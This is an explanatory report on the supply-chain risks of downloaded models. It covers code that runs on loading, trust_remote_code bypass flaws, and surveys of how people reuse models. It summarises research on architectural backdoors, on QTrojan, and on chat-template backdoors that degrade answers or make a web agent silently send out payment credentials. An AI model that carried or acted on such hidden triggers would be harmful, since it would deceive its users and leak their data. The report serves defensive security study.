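# Supply-chain risks of downloaded model architectures and pretrained components

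## What a downloaded model contains

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of arithmetic operations. Its architecture defines those operations and how they connect. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training. Designing an architecture takes expertise and training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so many people start from a model someone else has published. They often find it on a hub, a public site from which anyone can download models. The largest, Hugging Face, hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). As with other open-source software, anyone who builds on a downloaded model depends on the honesty and care of everyone who handled it earlier. Security researchers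 call that chain of people and files the supply chain.

Two papers on attacks through model architectures claim that people commonly reuse architectures designed by others. *QTrojan* (Chu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a conference paper on attacks against quantum neural networks (models that run as circuits of quantum gates), assumes a victim who receives a circuit from the attacker and trains it. It calls this case frequent because "most average users without domain knowledge tend to download a circuit architecture" designed by experts and train it on their own data, but it cites no source for this. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) says it is "extremely common" for practitioners to copy model definitions from open-source projects. It gives no figure, but notes that many slightly different versions of standard architectures are in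 circulation, which is some evidence of copying.

*QTrojan* claims that most users are non-experts, meaning they can run and train a model but could not design its architecture or judge an unfamiliar one. It also claims that these users download an architecture, rather than a finished model, and train it themselves. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, someone who downloads a chatbot and types questions into it is a non-expert user but does not train a downloaded architecture. The attack works on any non-expert who does train one, but the size of the risk depends on how many people do this.

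### The parts

Transformers, Hugging Face's software library for loading and running models, builds a model from a configuration and modelling code. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the configuration sets attributes such as the number of layers and the size of the vocabulary, and the code defines the layers and the mathematics inside them. The resulting model has random weights and is useless until someone trains it or loads trained weights into it.

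For well-known architectures, the modelling code is already in the library, and the download contains only settings and numbers. Other architectures have to come with their own Python code, which runs when the model is loaded, with the same privileges as any other program the user starts. Transformers is meant to run this code only if the user has consented by turning on `trust_remote_code`. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74%), and in every repository on two much smaller hubs, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab. Most Hugging Face users therefore seem to get their architectures from the library's maintainers rather than from the model's supplier. However, the Hugging Face figure counts all repositories equally, and one popular repository can matter more than thousands that nobody opens. It also leaves out people who copy code from projects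 elsewhere.

Some formats replace Python code with a computation graph, a stored list of operations and the connections between them. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) compared the common ones in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. SavedModel, the native format of Google's TensorFlow framework, holds a graph and weights and can run arbitrary code by design. ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, allows only predefined operators, which makes running arbitrary code unlikely. But Bober-Irizar and colleagues built hidden behaviour into an architecture using only common components, so a graph that is safe to load could still compute something its user does not want.

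Weights are only numbers, but loading the file that holds them can run code. The PyTorch framework traditionally saves weights with pickle, Python's format for saving objects, which carries this risk. Safetensors, the format Transformers prefers when it is available, avoids it, and PyTorch has a restricted mode that accepts only numerical arrays and simple values. Digregorio and colleagues observe that a weights-only file shifts the trust problem to the architecture code, which the user still has to get from somewhere.

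A language model also needs a tokenizer, which cuts text into numbered pieces called tokens. The tokenizer is often plain data, but a repository can supply a Python script to do the tokenizing. Siddiq and colleagues list such scripts among the files that run on loading, along with Python configuration files and the loading scripts (sometimes called entry points) that fetch and assemble everything else. PyTorch Hub relies entirely on loading scripts. Its loading command downloads a repository and runs the script inside.

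Configuration can also come as a plain text file of settings. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (2025) describes how a setting can point the loader to files in another repository, so an attacker who edits it can redirect the download. The security company Pluto Security disclosed a more serious flaw on 4 June 2026. According to *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, one field in a configuration file could make Transformers download and run code from a repository of the attacker's choice. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reported that this worked even where users had refused remote code. Version 5.3.0 fixed the flaw.

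The consent setting failed in other cases that year. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, records a nested configuration that overrode the setting for one type of model. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-44513* describes a similar bypass in Diffusers, a library for diffusion models, which checked one repository for custom code and then ran code from another. In a milder case, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported in September 2026 that some versions of Transformers copied a repository's Python file to disk before asking for consent. Running the file still required consent, but CERT/CC warned that a later, trusted load might run the leftover copy. Hugging Face disputed this, because the storage path includes an identifier unique to each revision of a repository, and rated the flaw low in severity.

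The chat template, the least familiar part, converts a list of messages into the single sequence of tokens that a language model reads, with markers showing who wrote what (Hugging Face, *Chat templates*). Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, stress that most templates are small programs, with conditions and loops, that run every time someone uses the model. In GGUF, a popular single-file format for compressed models, the template is stored in the same file as the weights. Volunteers make many of these files from models that companies release in another format, so the person who supplied the template may have no connection to the people who trained the weights.

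A downloaded quantum model has fewer parts than a classical one. In the circuits that Chu and colleagues attack, an encoding layer writes the input into qubits, a trainable block rotates them, and a measurement reads the answer. The arrangement of gates corresponds to the architecture, and the rotation angles correspond to the weights. The user also needs a file describing the current state of the quantum computer, and downloads a new one before each compilation. Their attack, QTrojan, hides extra gates in the circuit and hides the signal that activates them in that file.

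### Three ways of using a download

Bober-Irizar and colleagues distinguish three situations by what happens to the weights. In direct use, the user runs the model unchanged and checks only that it performs well on the data of interest. In fine-tuning, the user continues training the downloaded weights on new data. In retraining from scratch, the user keeps the architecture but trains new weights from random values. In the Transformers library, the choice between the last two can come down to a single command, because one command loads a model with its trained weights and another builds the same architecture with random ones.

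Their experiments used image classifiers, which have no tokenizer or chat template. The table extends their scheme to the other parts, on the assumption that users keep any part they have no reason to change.

| Part | Can it run code? | Direct use | Fine-tuning | Retraining from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture code or graph | Code: yes. Graph: depends on the format | Supplier's | Supplier's | Supplier's |
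| Weights | In some formats, such as pickle | Supplier's | Supplier's numbers, changed by the user's training | User's |
| Tokenizer | If it includes a script | Supplier's | Supplier's | Supplier's, unless the user builds a new one |
| Configuration | As a Python file, or through flaws in the library | Supplier's | Supplier's, apart from the user's edits | Supplier's, apart from the user's edits |
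| Chat template | Yes, normally confined to the template engine | Supplier's | Supplier's, unless the user writes another | Supplier's, unless the user writes another |
| Loading script | Yes | Supplier's | Supplier's | Supplier's |

*QTrojan* describes a user who belongs in or near the right-hand column. Retraining from scratch is the cautious choice for the weights because it removes everything the supplier stored in them, but it leaves every other row largely unchanged. Addressing the top row requires the ability to read an architecture, which a non-expert user lacks by definition.

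### Backdoors and their measures

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, usually a pattern in the input such as a patch of pixels or a phrase. A weight backdoor is stored in the model's learned weights, while an architectural backdoor is built into the operations the model performs. Bober-Irizar and colleagues report that their architectural backdoor survived retraining from scratch.

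Suppose a model sorts photographs of mushrooms into four species. A tester runs it on 1,000 photographs, 250 of each species, and it classifies 920 correctly. Its clean accuracy, the accuracy when the trigger is absent, is 92%. The tester then pastes a small yellow square into the corner of every photograph and repeats the test. If the square triggers an untargeted backdoor, one that only has to cause mistakes, the number of correct answers might drop to 250. Triggered accuracy would then be 25%, no better than guessing, and a value this low means the attack works.

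An attacker may instead want one particular answer, such as "chanterelle". If the model labels 960 of the 1,000 marked photographs as chanterelles, the attack success rate is 96%. Chu and colleagues count every input this way, but 250 of the photographs do show chanterelles, so even a perfect model without a backdoor would score 25%. Counting only the 750 photographs of other species would lower that model's score to zero, so two papers' success rates are comparable only if they count inputs the same way.

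Triggered accuracy also needs a baseline, because a patch covers part of the picture and can slightly reduce any model's accuracy. In one of Bober-Irizar and colleagues' tests, adding the trigger reduced the accuracy of a network with no backdoor from 81.4% to 77.8%. They therefore also report the ratio of clean to triggered accuracy, which was 1.05 for that network and would be about 3.7 for the untargeted mushroom model.

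None of this helps a user who does not know the trigger. Users usually check a downloaded model by measuring its accuracy on their own data, but this measures clean accuracy, which a competent attacker takes care to keep high.

### Three kinds of harm

People use "malicious model" to mean different things. Digregorio and colleagues study files that attack the user's computer by running the attacker's code when loaded. Siddiq and colleagues mention programs that open a remote connection for the attacker, record keystrokes or steal data. These attacks work even if the model never makes a prediction. Retraining the model doesn't protect the user, because the code has already run by the time training begins.

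A chat template can compromise the computer running a model, or it can make the model misbehave on a trigger while leaving the computer untouched. In 2024 a researcher disclosed that templates could run arbitrary code on machines using llama-cpp-python, a popular tool for running models locally. Developers can prevent this by restricting what a template may do. Fogel and colleagues' backdoor uses only features that every template engine has to support, so a system fully patched against the 2024 flaw remains exposed. When a chosen phrase appears in the user's message, the template adds an instruction to the text that the model receives. Across eighteen models, this cut average accuracy on factual questions from 90% to 15% without changing the weights.

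The remaining harm is that a model can leak the user's data. Fogel and colleagues demonstrated this on a web agent, a program that uses a language model to operate a browser. With a poisoned template, the agent silently sent out complete payment credentials. There was no report of a real victim. A trigger started the leak, as in other backdoors. The measures above would not detect it, because an agent could complete the purchase correctly, score full marks for accuracy, and still send the card details to someone else.

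## Interviews and surveys on why people reuse models

Most of the people researchers have asked about how they choose and check downloaded models build software or models for a living. Their answers are therefore a poor test of *QTrojan*'s claim that most users are non-experts, but they are better evidence on whether users download an architecture and train it themselves, as the paper also claims.

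Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 Hugging Face users for *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse*, which they describe as the first study of the subject. They ranked the hub's members by number of models contributed and wrote to the top 50 with paid accounts and the top 50 with free ones. The paper gives a response rate of 24%, but 12 out of 100 is 12%. The 12 participants had each contributed between 4 and 2,500 models. Five rated themselves expert in deep learning and seven intermediate, though some of the seven may never have designed an architecture.

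The participants described similar routines, which Jiang and colleagues combined into four steps. An engineer first decides whether to reuse a model, given the task and any limits on size, speed and licensing. The second step is to find an architecture that suits the problem and then a trained model that uses it, since many published models share one architecture. The engineer then downloads a few candidates, fine-tunes them and compares the results, trying others if none works well enough. The last step is deployment, when a model's size or poor documentation can still rule it out.

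In Jiang and colleagues' account, people choose the architecture and the weights separately but then take both. Most participants fine-tuned a published model, sometimes after extending its architecture, or built a new model on top of it. Jiang and colleagues report no one who kept an architecture and retrained it from scratch. However, the interviews were about pretrained models, so a participant who sometimes wanted only an architecture had little reason to mention it.

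Participants' main difficulties were practical. Ten of the 12 mentioned that model pages left out attributes such as the licence or details of the training data. Nine mentioned discrepancies between claimed and actual performance, and two of them could not reproduce the results after following the published steps, in some cases on the same hardware. Only three raised the risks of the models themselves, including privacy problems and the possibility that someone had trained a model maliciously.

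### Who answered, and who is missing

A newer survey, *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026), reached a larger and more varied group. In April and May 2026, it invited people whose public GitHub code loads a Hugging Face model, whom it calls consumers, and 95 replied, about 5% of those invited. It also surveyed 50 people who publish models. Of the 95 consumers, 42.1% were application developers, 37.9% integrated models into other systems, and two in five had between one and three years of experience. Some of them probably could not judge an unfamiliar architecture, but the published results do not show how many. The method also misses anyone who uses models without publishing code, and people who had trouble with a model may have been more inclined to reply.

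Beginners are easier to find on public forums. In *Deep Learning Model Reuse in the HuggingFace Community*, Taraghi, Dorcelus and colleagues (2024) sorted the difficulties that users described in 455 discussions on Hugging Face's forums between 2020 and 2023. The largest category, at 14.4%, was using and understanding models, and nearly half of it came from people who could not follow how a model was defined or what it did. Another 7.6% came from people who described a task and asked how to approach it. Taraghi and colleagues also looked for the underlying causes of 72 problems that had an accepted answer. In 42 cases the cause was a gap in the user's knowledge, of programming or other practical matters in 12 cases, theory in seven, and Hugging Face's own tools in the rest. The threads show that non-experts use the hub, but not what share of all users they make up, because people post on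 forums when they are stuck.

Natural scientists might also use models without being able to design them. *An Empirical Investigation of Pre-Trained Deep Learning Model Reuse* (Synovic, Ryzka and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 6,956 natural-science papers from four open-access publishers and found 1,833 that reused a pretrained model. In 1,329 of these (72.5%, although the paper prints 70.29%), the scientists adapted the model to a new task. Scientists rebuilt a model from a published description in only 50 papers. The labels are approximate because the researchers checked only 20 of the language model's answers by hand when refining its instructions.

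These figures leave out scientists who train a standard architecture from random values, because they are not reusing a pretrained model. Their papers would fall among the 2,823 others that used deep learning, which the study does not break down. Some of those papers presumably used an architecture that someone else had designed. The figures therefore may not count against *QTrojan*'s account, even though adapting a pretrained model normally means keeping its weights.

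The closest match to *QTrojan*'s user may be a biologist who studies microscope images. Biologists often need software to find and outline cells, and several tools now let them train a neural network for this without designing one. *Artificial intelligence in experimental and clinical in vitro analysis*, a review, gives the example of ZeroCostDL4Mic, a platform on which researchers without much computing expertise can train their own models. Another review, *How innovations in methodology offer new prospects for volume electron microscopy*, lists several image-analysis programs with built-in architectures and adds that users generally judge the results by eye, without performance statistics. *A Postdoctoral Training Program in Bioimage Analysis* cites global surveys in which users of such software were not always comfortable with computing. According to *F-BIAS*, a paper about a national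 support service for biological image analysis, the field changes so fast that non-experts find it very difficult to keep up.

So people do train architectures they could not have designed, although none of these papers reports how many. Their situation differs from that of the victim in *QTrojan* because in most of these programs, the tool's maintainers supply the architecture. An attacker would have to get a malicious design into the tool itself, not just upload one to a hub.

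Studies of how students choose and check models are hard to find, if there are any. Some research leaves students out on purpose. *Exploring the Lifecycle and Maintenance Practices of Pre-Trained Models* (2025), a plan for a study of open-source projects, planned to exclude books, tutorials and courses as outside its scope. Yet a student following a tutorial may well train an architecture without understanding it.

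These studies cover users of AI coding assistants only in passing. In Ajibode and colleagues' survey, 7.4% of consumers used AI chatbots to find models, and one respondent described asking AI assistants or community forums for missing details as a last resort. An assistant could also pick a model for someone who never opens the model's page, but the survey's results do not cover this. None of these studies set out to include people who train quantum circuits, the group that *QTrojan* makes its claim about.

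### Reasons for reuse

The reason users give most directly is the computing power needed to train a model. Three of Jiang and colleagues' participants said they reused models because they lacked the computing resources to train their own. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (Jones, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) cites 1.72 million graphics-processor hours to train Llama-2-70B, a large language model. Synovic and colleagues suggest that scientists adapt existing models for the same reason, but they studied papers rather than asking the scientists.

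However, cost is mainly a reason to keep the downloaded weights. Someone who takes only the architecture still has to pay to train it from scratch, so saving money cannot explain that choice. It makes more sense when the model is small enough to train cheaply, or when the user's data differ so much from the original data that the old weights help little.

The difficulty of designing a network would explain architecture-only reuse much better, but there is less evidence for it. Jiang and colleagues state as background that architectures have become more complex and harder to create. Their participants did not give this as a reason, though they looked for architectures that someone had already built for their kind of problem. One participant would not use a "weird architecture" even if its documented performance was higher. That habit might protect an engineer from an obviously strange design,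 but not from a standard one that someone has quietly altered. People in the forum threads struggle to understand models, so they probably could not design one, but this is an inference. A survey could ask people whether they could have designed the model they use, but these surveys report no such question.

People also choose models by reputation, which can come from benchmark results or a well-known maker. Among Ajibode and colleagues' consumers, 26.4% called benchmark or leaderboard results critical when choosing a model, fewer than said the same of its size (40.3%), documentation (37.5%) or licence (34.7%). Many also doubted published results, and 42.1% listed performance that falls short of the claims among their top three concerns, more than chose any other risk. Jiang and colleagues' participants commonly chose models from companies such as Google and Meta, partly because they believed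 these companies had cleaned their training data carefully. In the 2026 survey, however, only 12.5% of consumers said it was critical that a model came from a known organisation.

The last reason is convenience, which includes using whatever the standard library loads most easily. All of Jiang and colleagues' participants preferred models from hubs to models from GitHub projects, even when they had found the architecture in a paper. Some did not want to spend much time working out someone else's scripts. Jones and colleagues found that 80% of models derived from other models used the Transformers library. This is consistent with people following the default, but the original models may also have been written for Transformers already, so nobody had a reason to switch. In online discussions that Siddiq and colleagues analysed, developers asked for custom model code to go into the official libraries,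 so that the maintainers would decide whether to accept it and developers would no longer need to allow remote code.

Relying on a few maintainers makes it harder for an unknown supplier to reach users, but it also means one bad change to a major library could affect a very large number of people.

### Security settings and how safe people feel

Users seldom bring up security unprompted. Security and privacy together accounted for nine (1.2%) of the difficulties that Taraghi and colleagues coded. When Ajibode and colleagues gave consumers a list of 11 risks and asked for their top three, 18.9% chose security vulnerabilities in a model's weights or code.

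Digregorio and colleagues tested whether settings and hubs that promise security make people feel safer. They recruited through social media and by contacting professionals directly, and they did not reveal that the survey was about security, so that participants would react naturally. Of the 62 people who completed the survey, the analysis covers only the 53 who had loaded or shared models. The main field was machine learning or AI for 33 of them, cybersecurity for nine, and a related field for the other 11. This was another fairly experienced group, with an average self-rating of 3.47 for machine learning expertise on a scale from 1 (basic familiarity) to 5 (expert).

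Participants rated their comfort with each of four short scripts that load a shared model, on a scale from 1 to 10. They gave reasons for any discomfort, either from a list or in their own words. Two of the scripts used Keras, a library for building neural networks, and differed only in whether `safe_mode` was on. The other two used PyTorch and differed only in whether its restricted loading mode, `weights_only`, was on.

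| Setting | Average comfort, off | Average comfort, on | Concerned that the file could run code, off | Concerned that the file could run code, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keras `safe_mode` | 4.5 | 7.8 | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch `weights_only` | 5.9 | 7.0 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

Digregorio and colleagues used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether the changes in comfort could be due to chance. The test ranks the differences between each person's two ratings by size, then compares the increases with the decreases. For Keras, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 3 times in a billion (*p* = 3.14 × 10⁻⁹), and the effect size was 0.87 out of a maximum of 1. For PyTorch, the effect was smaller (0.42) but still unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.0054).

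People therefore felt safer with the settings on, but it is less clear how much of this came from the wording. Both settings block some attacks, so a well-informed user should also feel somewhat safer with them on. To isolate the effect of a name like "safe mode", the study would have needed a setting that did the same thing under a neutral name. Participants also saw both versions of each script, and the contrast may have suggested which answer made sense.

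Digregorio and colleagues had found ways to run code in Keras even with safe mode on, so it is more worrying that only eight of the 53 participants were still concerned about this. Four of the nine cybersecurity specialists remained concerned, compared with four of the other 44 participants. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that expertise in machine learning does not make people very suspicious of a setting presented as safe.

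The PyTorch answers are more relevant to architectures because Digregorio and colleagues told participants that with `weights_only` on, they would have to supply the model's definition separately, possibly by importing shared code. Concern about code execution still fell by more than half, even though users would have to get code from somewhere else. The researchers think this extra step may be why comfort rose less than it did for Keras.

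Of the 53 respondents, 39 (73.6%) said they would be more comfortable loading a model from a hub with security scanners, such as Hugging Face. The statistical tests did not cover this answer. There was also no comparison with a hub that does no scanning, so some of the extra comfort may come from a familiar name.

Siddiq and colleagues analyzed over 600 developer discussions and found that many users misunderstood the `trust_remote_code` setting. These users thought that turning it on only let the library load metadata (descriptive information about a model), when it also lets the library run the supplier's code. Others confused the setting with choosing a fixed version of a model. Some developers understood the danger and edited model files by hand so they could leave the setting off. The two researchers who sorted the posts agreed only moderately (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect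 agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), so the boundaries between these groups are rough.

### What users take on trust

Few respondents said outright what they were trusting when they reused models, but their habits imply at least five assumptions. The evidence for some of these assumptions is much stronger than for others.

People who reuse a model may assume that its author is who the page says. Ajibode and colleagues asked consumers how they verify the base model, meaning the earlier model a download derives from. The most common method, used by 40.0%, was to read the hub's tags and model cards, the description pages that accompany models, which uploaders largely write themselves. Another 34.7% consulted academic publications, 24.2% relied on the organisation's reputation, and 14.7% audited the model by hand or inspected its weights. Reputation helps only if the organisation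 actually uploaded the model. When Jiang and colleagues checked Hugging Face in 2022, only 199 of 6,243 organisations (3.2%) had verified their identity by showing that they controlled a web domain. Siddiq and colleagues point out that a verified badge confirms who an organisation is, not that anyone has audited its code. The badge also gives no protection if an attacker takes over the account.

People also assume that somebody has vetted a popular model. Almost all of Jiang and colleagues' participants valued popularity, and most used it to choose between models because they took it as a sign of the community's trust. By contrast, Ajibode and colleagues found that only 13.9% of consumers called download figures critical. Likes ranked lowest of the ten kinds of information listed, with 8.3% calling them critical. Practice may have changed between the studies, or the results may differ because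 of the questions asked, since people can find popularity useful without considering it critical. Popularity might also influence people without their noticing, for example if a hub shows popular models first.

Measurements of the hub are consistent with the idea that popularity guides choice, but do not prove it. Jones and colleagues found that more popular models had more descendants (models that other people derived from them), but descendants can also draw attention to a model, so the influence could run in either direction. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found that popular Hugging Face models had longer model cards, more code examples and more links to code and papers than unpopular ones. These features make a model easier to use, but they are not evidence that anyone has checked it for a backdoor, and a malicious supplier can also write a long model card.

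Nearly three-quarters of Digregorio and colleagues' participants said that a hub with scanners would reassure them, which is good evidence that people believe the hub has checked the file. This belief is partly right for Hugging Face, which scans every upload for malware, dangerous pickle files and leaked passwords, according to Siddiq and colleagues. However, the scanners look for known patterns, and no person has to review a model before it becomes public. Siddiq and colleagues found no documented automatic scanning on three other hubs, ModelScope, OpenCSG and PyTorch Hub.

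The Keras answers are the best evidence that users trust formats and settings described as "safe". But Google's security team, replying to one of Digregorio and colleagues' reports, wrote that a true safe mode for loading models in Python is not really possible because models are code.

The assumption that matters most for *QTrojan*'s user is that training on one's own data cleans a model, but the evidence that people believe this is the weakest. The closest evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, some of whose participants said they cared less about a model's quality and maintenance as long as they could fine-tune it. They were talking about ordinary defects and may think differently about deliberate attacks. Retraining from scratch would clean the weights but not the architecture. A survey could measure how many people believe training cleans a model by asking which parts of a downloaded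 model they think it replaces.

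## Measurements of reuse on public repositories

Model hubs and code-sharing sites record what people download and which models their code refers to. These records cover far more people than any interview study and do not depend on memory. But they do not show who the people are or why they chose a model, and someone can download a model or refer to it in code without ever running it.

### Size of the main hub

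At the end of October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models, about 50% more than the 2.1 million that Siddiq and colleagues reported for January. According to theCUBE Research, a technology analyst firm, about 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads.

Estimates differ on the share of downloads that goes to the most popular models. Hugging Face's spring 2026 report on its own hub attributes 49.6% of downloads to the 200 most popular models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of downloads up to August 2025, gives the same percentage for 2,875 models. The two may have counted downloads differently and matched by chance, or one may pair the percentage with the wrong number of models. Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets* covers only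 the 3,000 most-downloaded models on 9 July 2026. The top ten accounted for 24.8% of that group's downloads, and the top 100 for 53.4%.

A malicious model from an unknown uploader will therefore usually attract very few downloads, whereas a malicious change to one of the top models could reach a huge number of people. New models do reach the top, however. Jones and colleagues compared the 1,000 most-downloaded models at four dates between June 2022 and April 2024 and found that about half the list changed from one date to the next. Across the four dates, 2,535 different models appeared in the top 1,000, compared with 1,127 packages on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software.

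Download counts are a rough guide to use. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a study of open language models, warns that automated tests, bots and repeated requests inflate the counts, especially for small models. It adds that the effect may be stronger for non-standard architectures, because developers use small examples of them in tests. The counts can also be too low, since a company can download a model once and then run its own copy indefinitely. The report still found that other usage data followed the same trends. *Learning From the Best* repeated its analysis without the 670 most-downloaded of its 66,909 models, and the main results hardly changed. A few extreme counts therefore do not explain its findings, but automated requests could still affect the counts for the other models.

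According to theCUBE Research, only one model appeared in both the 25 most downloaded and the 25 most liked of 2026. A user who takes popularity as a sign of quality would therefore find very different models depending on which list they used.

### Flagged models in other people's code

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026), the largest study of what happens to models after download, starts from 16,977 Hugging Face models that already carry a security warning. The models come from a database run by Protect AI, a security company whose scan results also appear on Hugging Face. The database flags three kinds of threat: files that can run code when loaded, models with unsafe operations that run during use, and backdoors hidden in the architecture.

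To find out who used these models, the researchers searched GitHub for files containing each model's exact full identifier (the uploader's name followed by the model's name). They also recorded any software packages that the matching repositories published. On Hugging Face, they found derivatives through the tags that name a model's parent, and searched the code of Spaces, which are web applications hosted there.

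| Where they looked | Flagged models found | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 places in 5,040 repositories |
| Packages published from that code | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 repositories |
| Fine-tuned derivatives on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that developers widely adopt these models despite public warnings. Their counts show that flagged models appear in a lot of code, but are not enough to show that developers used them despite the warnings. Some developers may have written their code before anyone flagged the model. The study also does not compare flagged models with unflagged ones, so readers cannot tell whether developers avoid flagged models, prefer them or ignore the warnings.

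An automatic scan can also flag a harmless model because its file format allows code to run. The most frequently referenced model in the study is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for testing software. Its name appears in 976 places in 350 repositories, and Nguyen and colleagues say developers mainly use it in automated tests.

The researchers did not run any of the programs, and they acknowledge that a reference does not prove that a program loads the model. In a later analysis, they kept only Python files that were not tests, which left 817 of the 5,040 repositories (16%). They analysed the vulnerabilities of 289 models in this smaller collection, or 1.7% of the original 16,977. That is far below 22.1%, but it leaves out real uses in other programming languages. Both figures miss private code and programs that build a model's name from several pieces of text, so the true share could be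 higher than 22.1%.

### One model and its derivatives

Excluding test models, the flagged model with the most references is a sentiment classifier that Nguyen and colleagues call distilbert-student. It has more than 655,000 downloads. Protect AI's database flags it because its pickle file could run code when loaded. The researchers describe it as confirmed malicious in one place and treat it as vulnerable elsewhere, but they do not identify any harmful code in it.

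The model's name appears in 594 places across 449 GitHub repositories. One of these repositories belongs to Activepieces, an open-source workflow automation tool that names the model in its Hugging Face plugin. The project also publishes container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) built from the same code. Nguyen and colleagues count five repositories that distribute the model this way. However, a plugin can name a model that runs on someone else's server, in which case people who install the image never load the model file.

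On Hugging Face, 82 applications use distilbert-student, and other people have fine-tuned it into 24 new models. Only four of these have moved to safetensors, and the other 20 still use the older format. Most have not been scanned, but several of the scanned models triggered warnings about their pickle files. Some applications load a model directly, which could run code from its file on Hugging Face's servers. Nguyen and colleagues call this a plausible risk but do not report an attack.

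Malicious code in a model's original pickle file would not normally end up in a derivative, because someone who fine-tunes the model saves the new weights in a new file. But the derivative would keep an architectural backdoor, and perhaps a weight backdoor too.

The wider figures on inheritance are hard to interpret. Of the 419 derivatives in the study, 43 were also flagged. Nguyen and colleagues report that only 57 of the 3,765 flagged models with a declared parent had a flagged one, so few of these flags can have come from a declared parent. Many relationships may also be missing, because the study relied on tags that uploaders largely supply themselves.

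Jones and colleagues found only a weak link between how often a model is downloaded and how many descendants it has. On their fitted line, a model with ten times as many downloads would have about 1.4 times as many descendants. A malicious supplier could therefore spread an architecture through the descendants of a model that is not among the most downloaded.

### How programs load flagged models

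Nguyen and colleagues also studied how developers handle these models in code. In the 1,156 Python files from the 817 remaining repositories, they replaced the name of every flagged model with the same placeholder. They then used a program called Joern to turn each file into a graph, with nodes for parts of the program, such as function calls, and edges for the movement of values and the order of operations. They traced the placeholder through each graph and discarded the unrelated parts. They also gave equivalent operations the same label, so that files that took the same steps with different variable names would produce matching graphs.

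An algorithm then searched for the 50 most frequent arrangements around the placeholder in each software framework. It found 809 in total, and 195 were left once the researchers had removed those that were only part of a larger one. They sorted these into four types:

- The program passes the model's name straight to a function that downloads or loads it.
- It stores the name in a variable first.
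- It sends the name through a function that the developer wrote.
- It loads or downloads the model only if some condition holds, such as the file not already being on disk.

None of the patterns checked where the model came from or whether anyone had altered it. The conditions in the last type only determined which model to load or whether to download it.

This is good evidence that such checks are not a routine part of loading a model, but weaker evidence that nobody makes them. A check that only a few developers had written would have been too rare to appear. The researchers also removed most text constants from the graphs, which could have hidden cases where a developer had fixed the download to one revision of a model. Hugging Face recommends fixing the revision, which at least prevents a supplier from changing the files later. Companies may also check models with a separate program before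 their developers use them. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their patterns do not prove that validation is entirely absent.

They then looked for places where a program loaded a flagged model in a way that its flaw could affect. Of the 554 places they examined, 553 met their criteria for vulnerable use, and 533 of those involved files that can run code on loading. In 272 of the 533, the developer had used a function that they classed as having no safeguard. In the other 261, the developer had omitted or turned off an available safeguard.

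Omitting a safeguard is not always dangerous, since a program that does not request safetensors may still receive it because Transformers defaults to that format. The published count of 261 does not separate such omissions from deliberate decisions to turn protection off.

The scanner flagged none of the 289 models in this part of the study for a backdoor. Architectural backdoors may be rare in real projects, or the scanner may miss them. The study provides evidence of exposure to attacks on the user's computer, but no example of someone using a model with a malicious architecture.

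### Custom code and consent

Suppliers usually have to include custom code to publish a new architecture on Hugging Face. Siddiq and colleagues counted a repository as containing custom code if it had the hub's custom-code tag or included Python files with certain standard names. They found custom code in 1.74% of repositories on Hugging Face, 3.20% of 192,556 on OpenCSG, and 4.65% of 68,736 on ModelScope. Some of these files define a tokenizer or a configuration, so the share of repositories that supply an architecture is probably smaller.

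People created fewer than 100 repositories for custom models a month on Hugging Face in late 2022, compared with 4,898 in April 2025, the highest monthly figure. Siddiq and colleagues link that peak to the release of two families of language models, Llama 4 and Qwen3, but their evidence is mainly the timing. Text-generation models made up 64.4% of the custom models on the hub.

The repositories on the five hubs contained 128,487 Python files. Siddiq and colleagues traced the function calls and found that 67,009 of the files could run while a model loads. Three tools that look for weaknesses in code each flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code. Many of the findings were minor, and 78% of one tool's findings concerned a routine debugging statement. A fourth tool searched for signs of malware and flagged 7% of the repositories, but more than four-fifths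 of its matches were to the signature of a 3D graphics format. The researchers did not regard the matches as clear evidence of malware.

These figures show how many suppliers offer custom code, but not how often users agree to run it. The closest available count comes from Nguyen and colleagues, who found 48 places where a developer had turned on `trust_remote_code` when loading models with Transformers. Their collection included 470 files that used Transformers, so this is roughly one case for every ten files, although one file can contain several. All the files in the collection refer to flagged models, so the rate may be quite different elsewhere.

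The online discussions that Siddiq and colleagues analysed help explain why people turn the setting on. Of the 612 items in the final set, 297 were pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and 222 were reports of problems on GitHub, so software developers probably wrote most of them.

Many of these developers simply wanted a model to work. Some tools did not pass the setting on to the function that loads the model, and some cloud services did not allow remote code at all. Other developers could not work out where to put the setting, or assumed it worked the same way for every model. Some did not know which of the supplier's files the setting allowed to run. When a program fails until the setting is on, developers have a strong practical reason to turn it on without looking into the risks.

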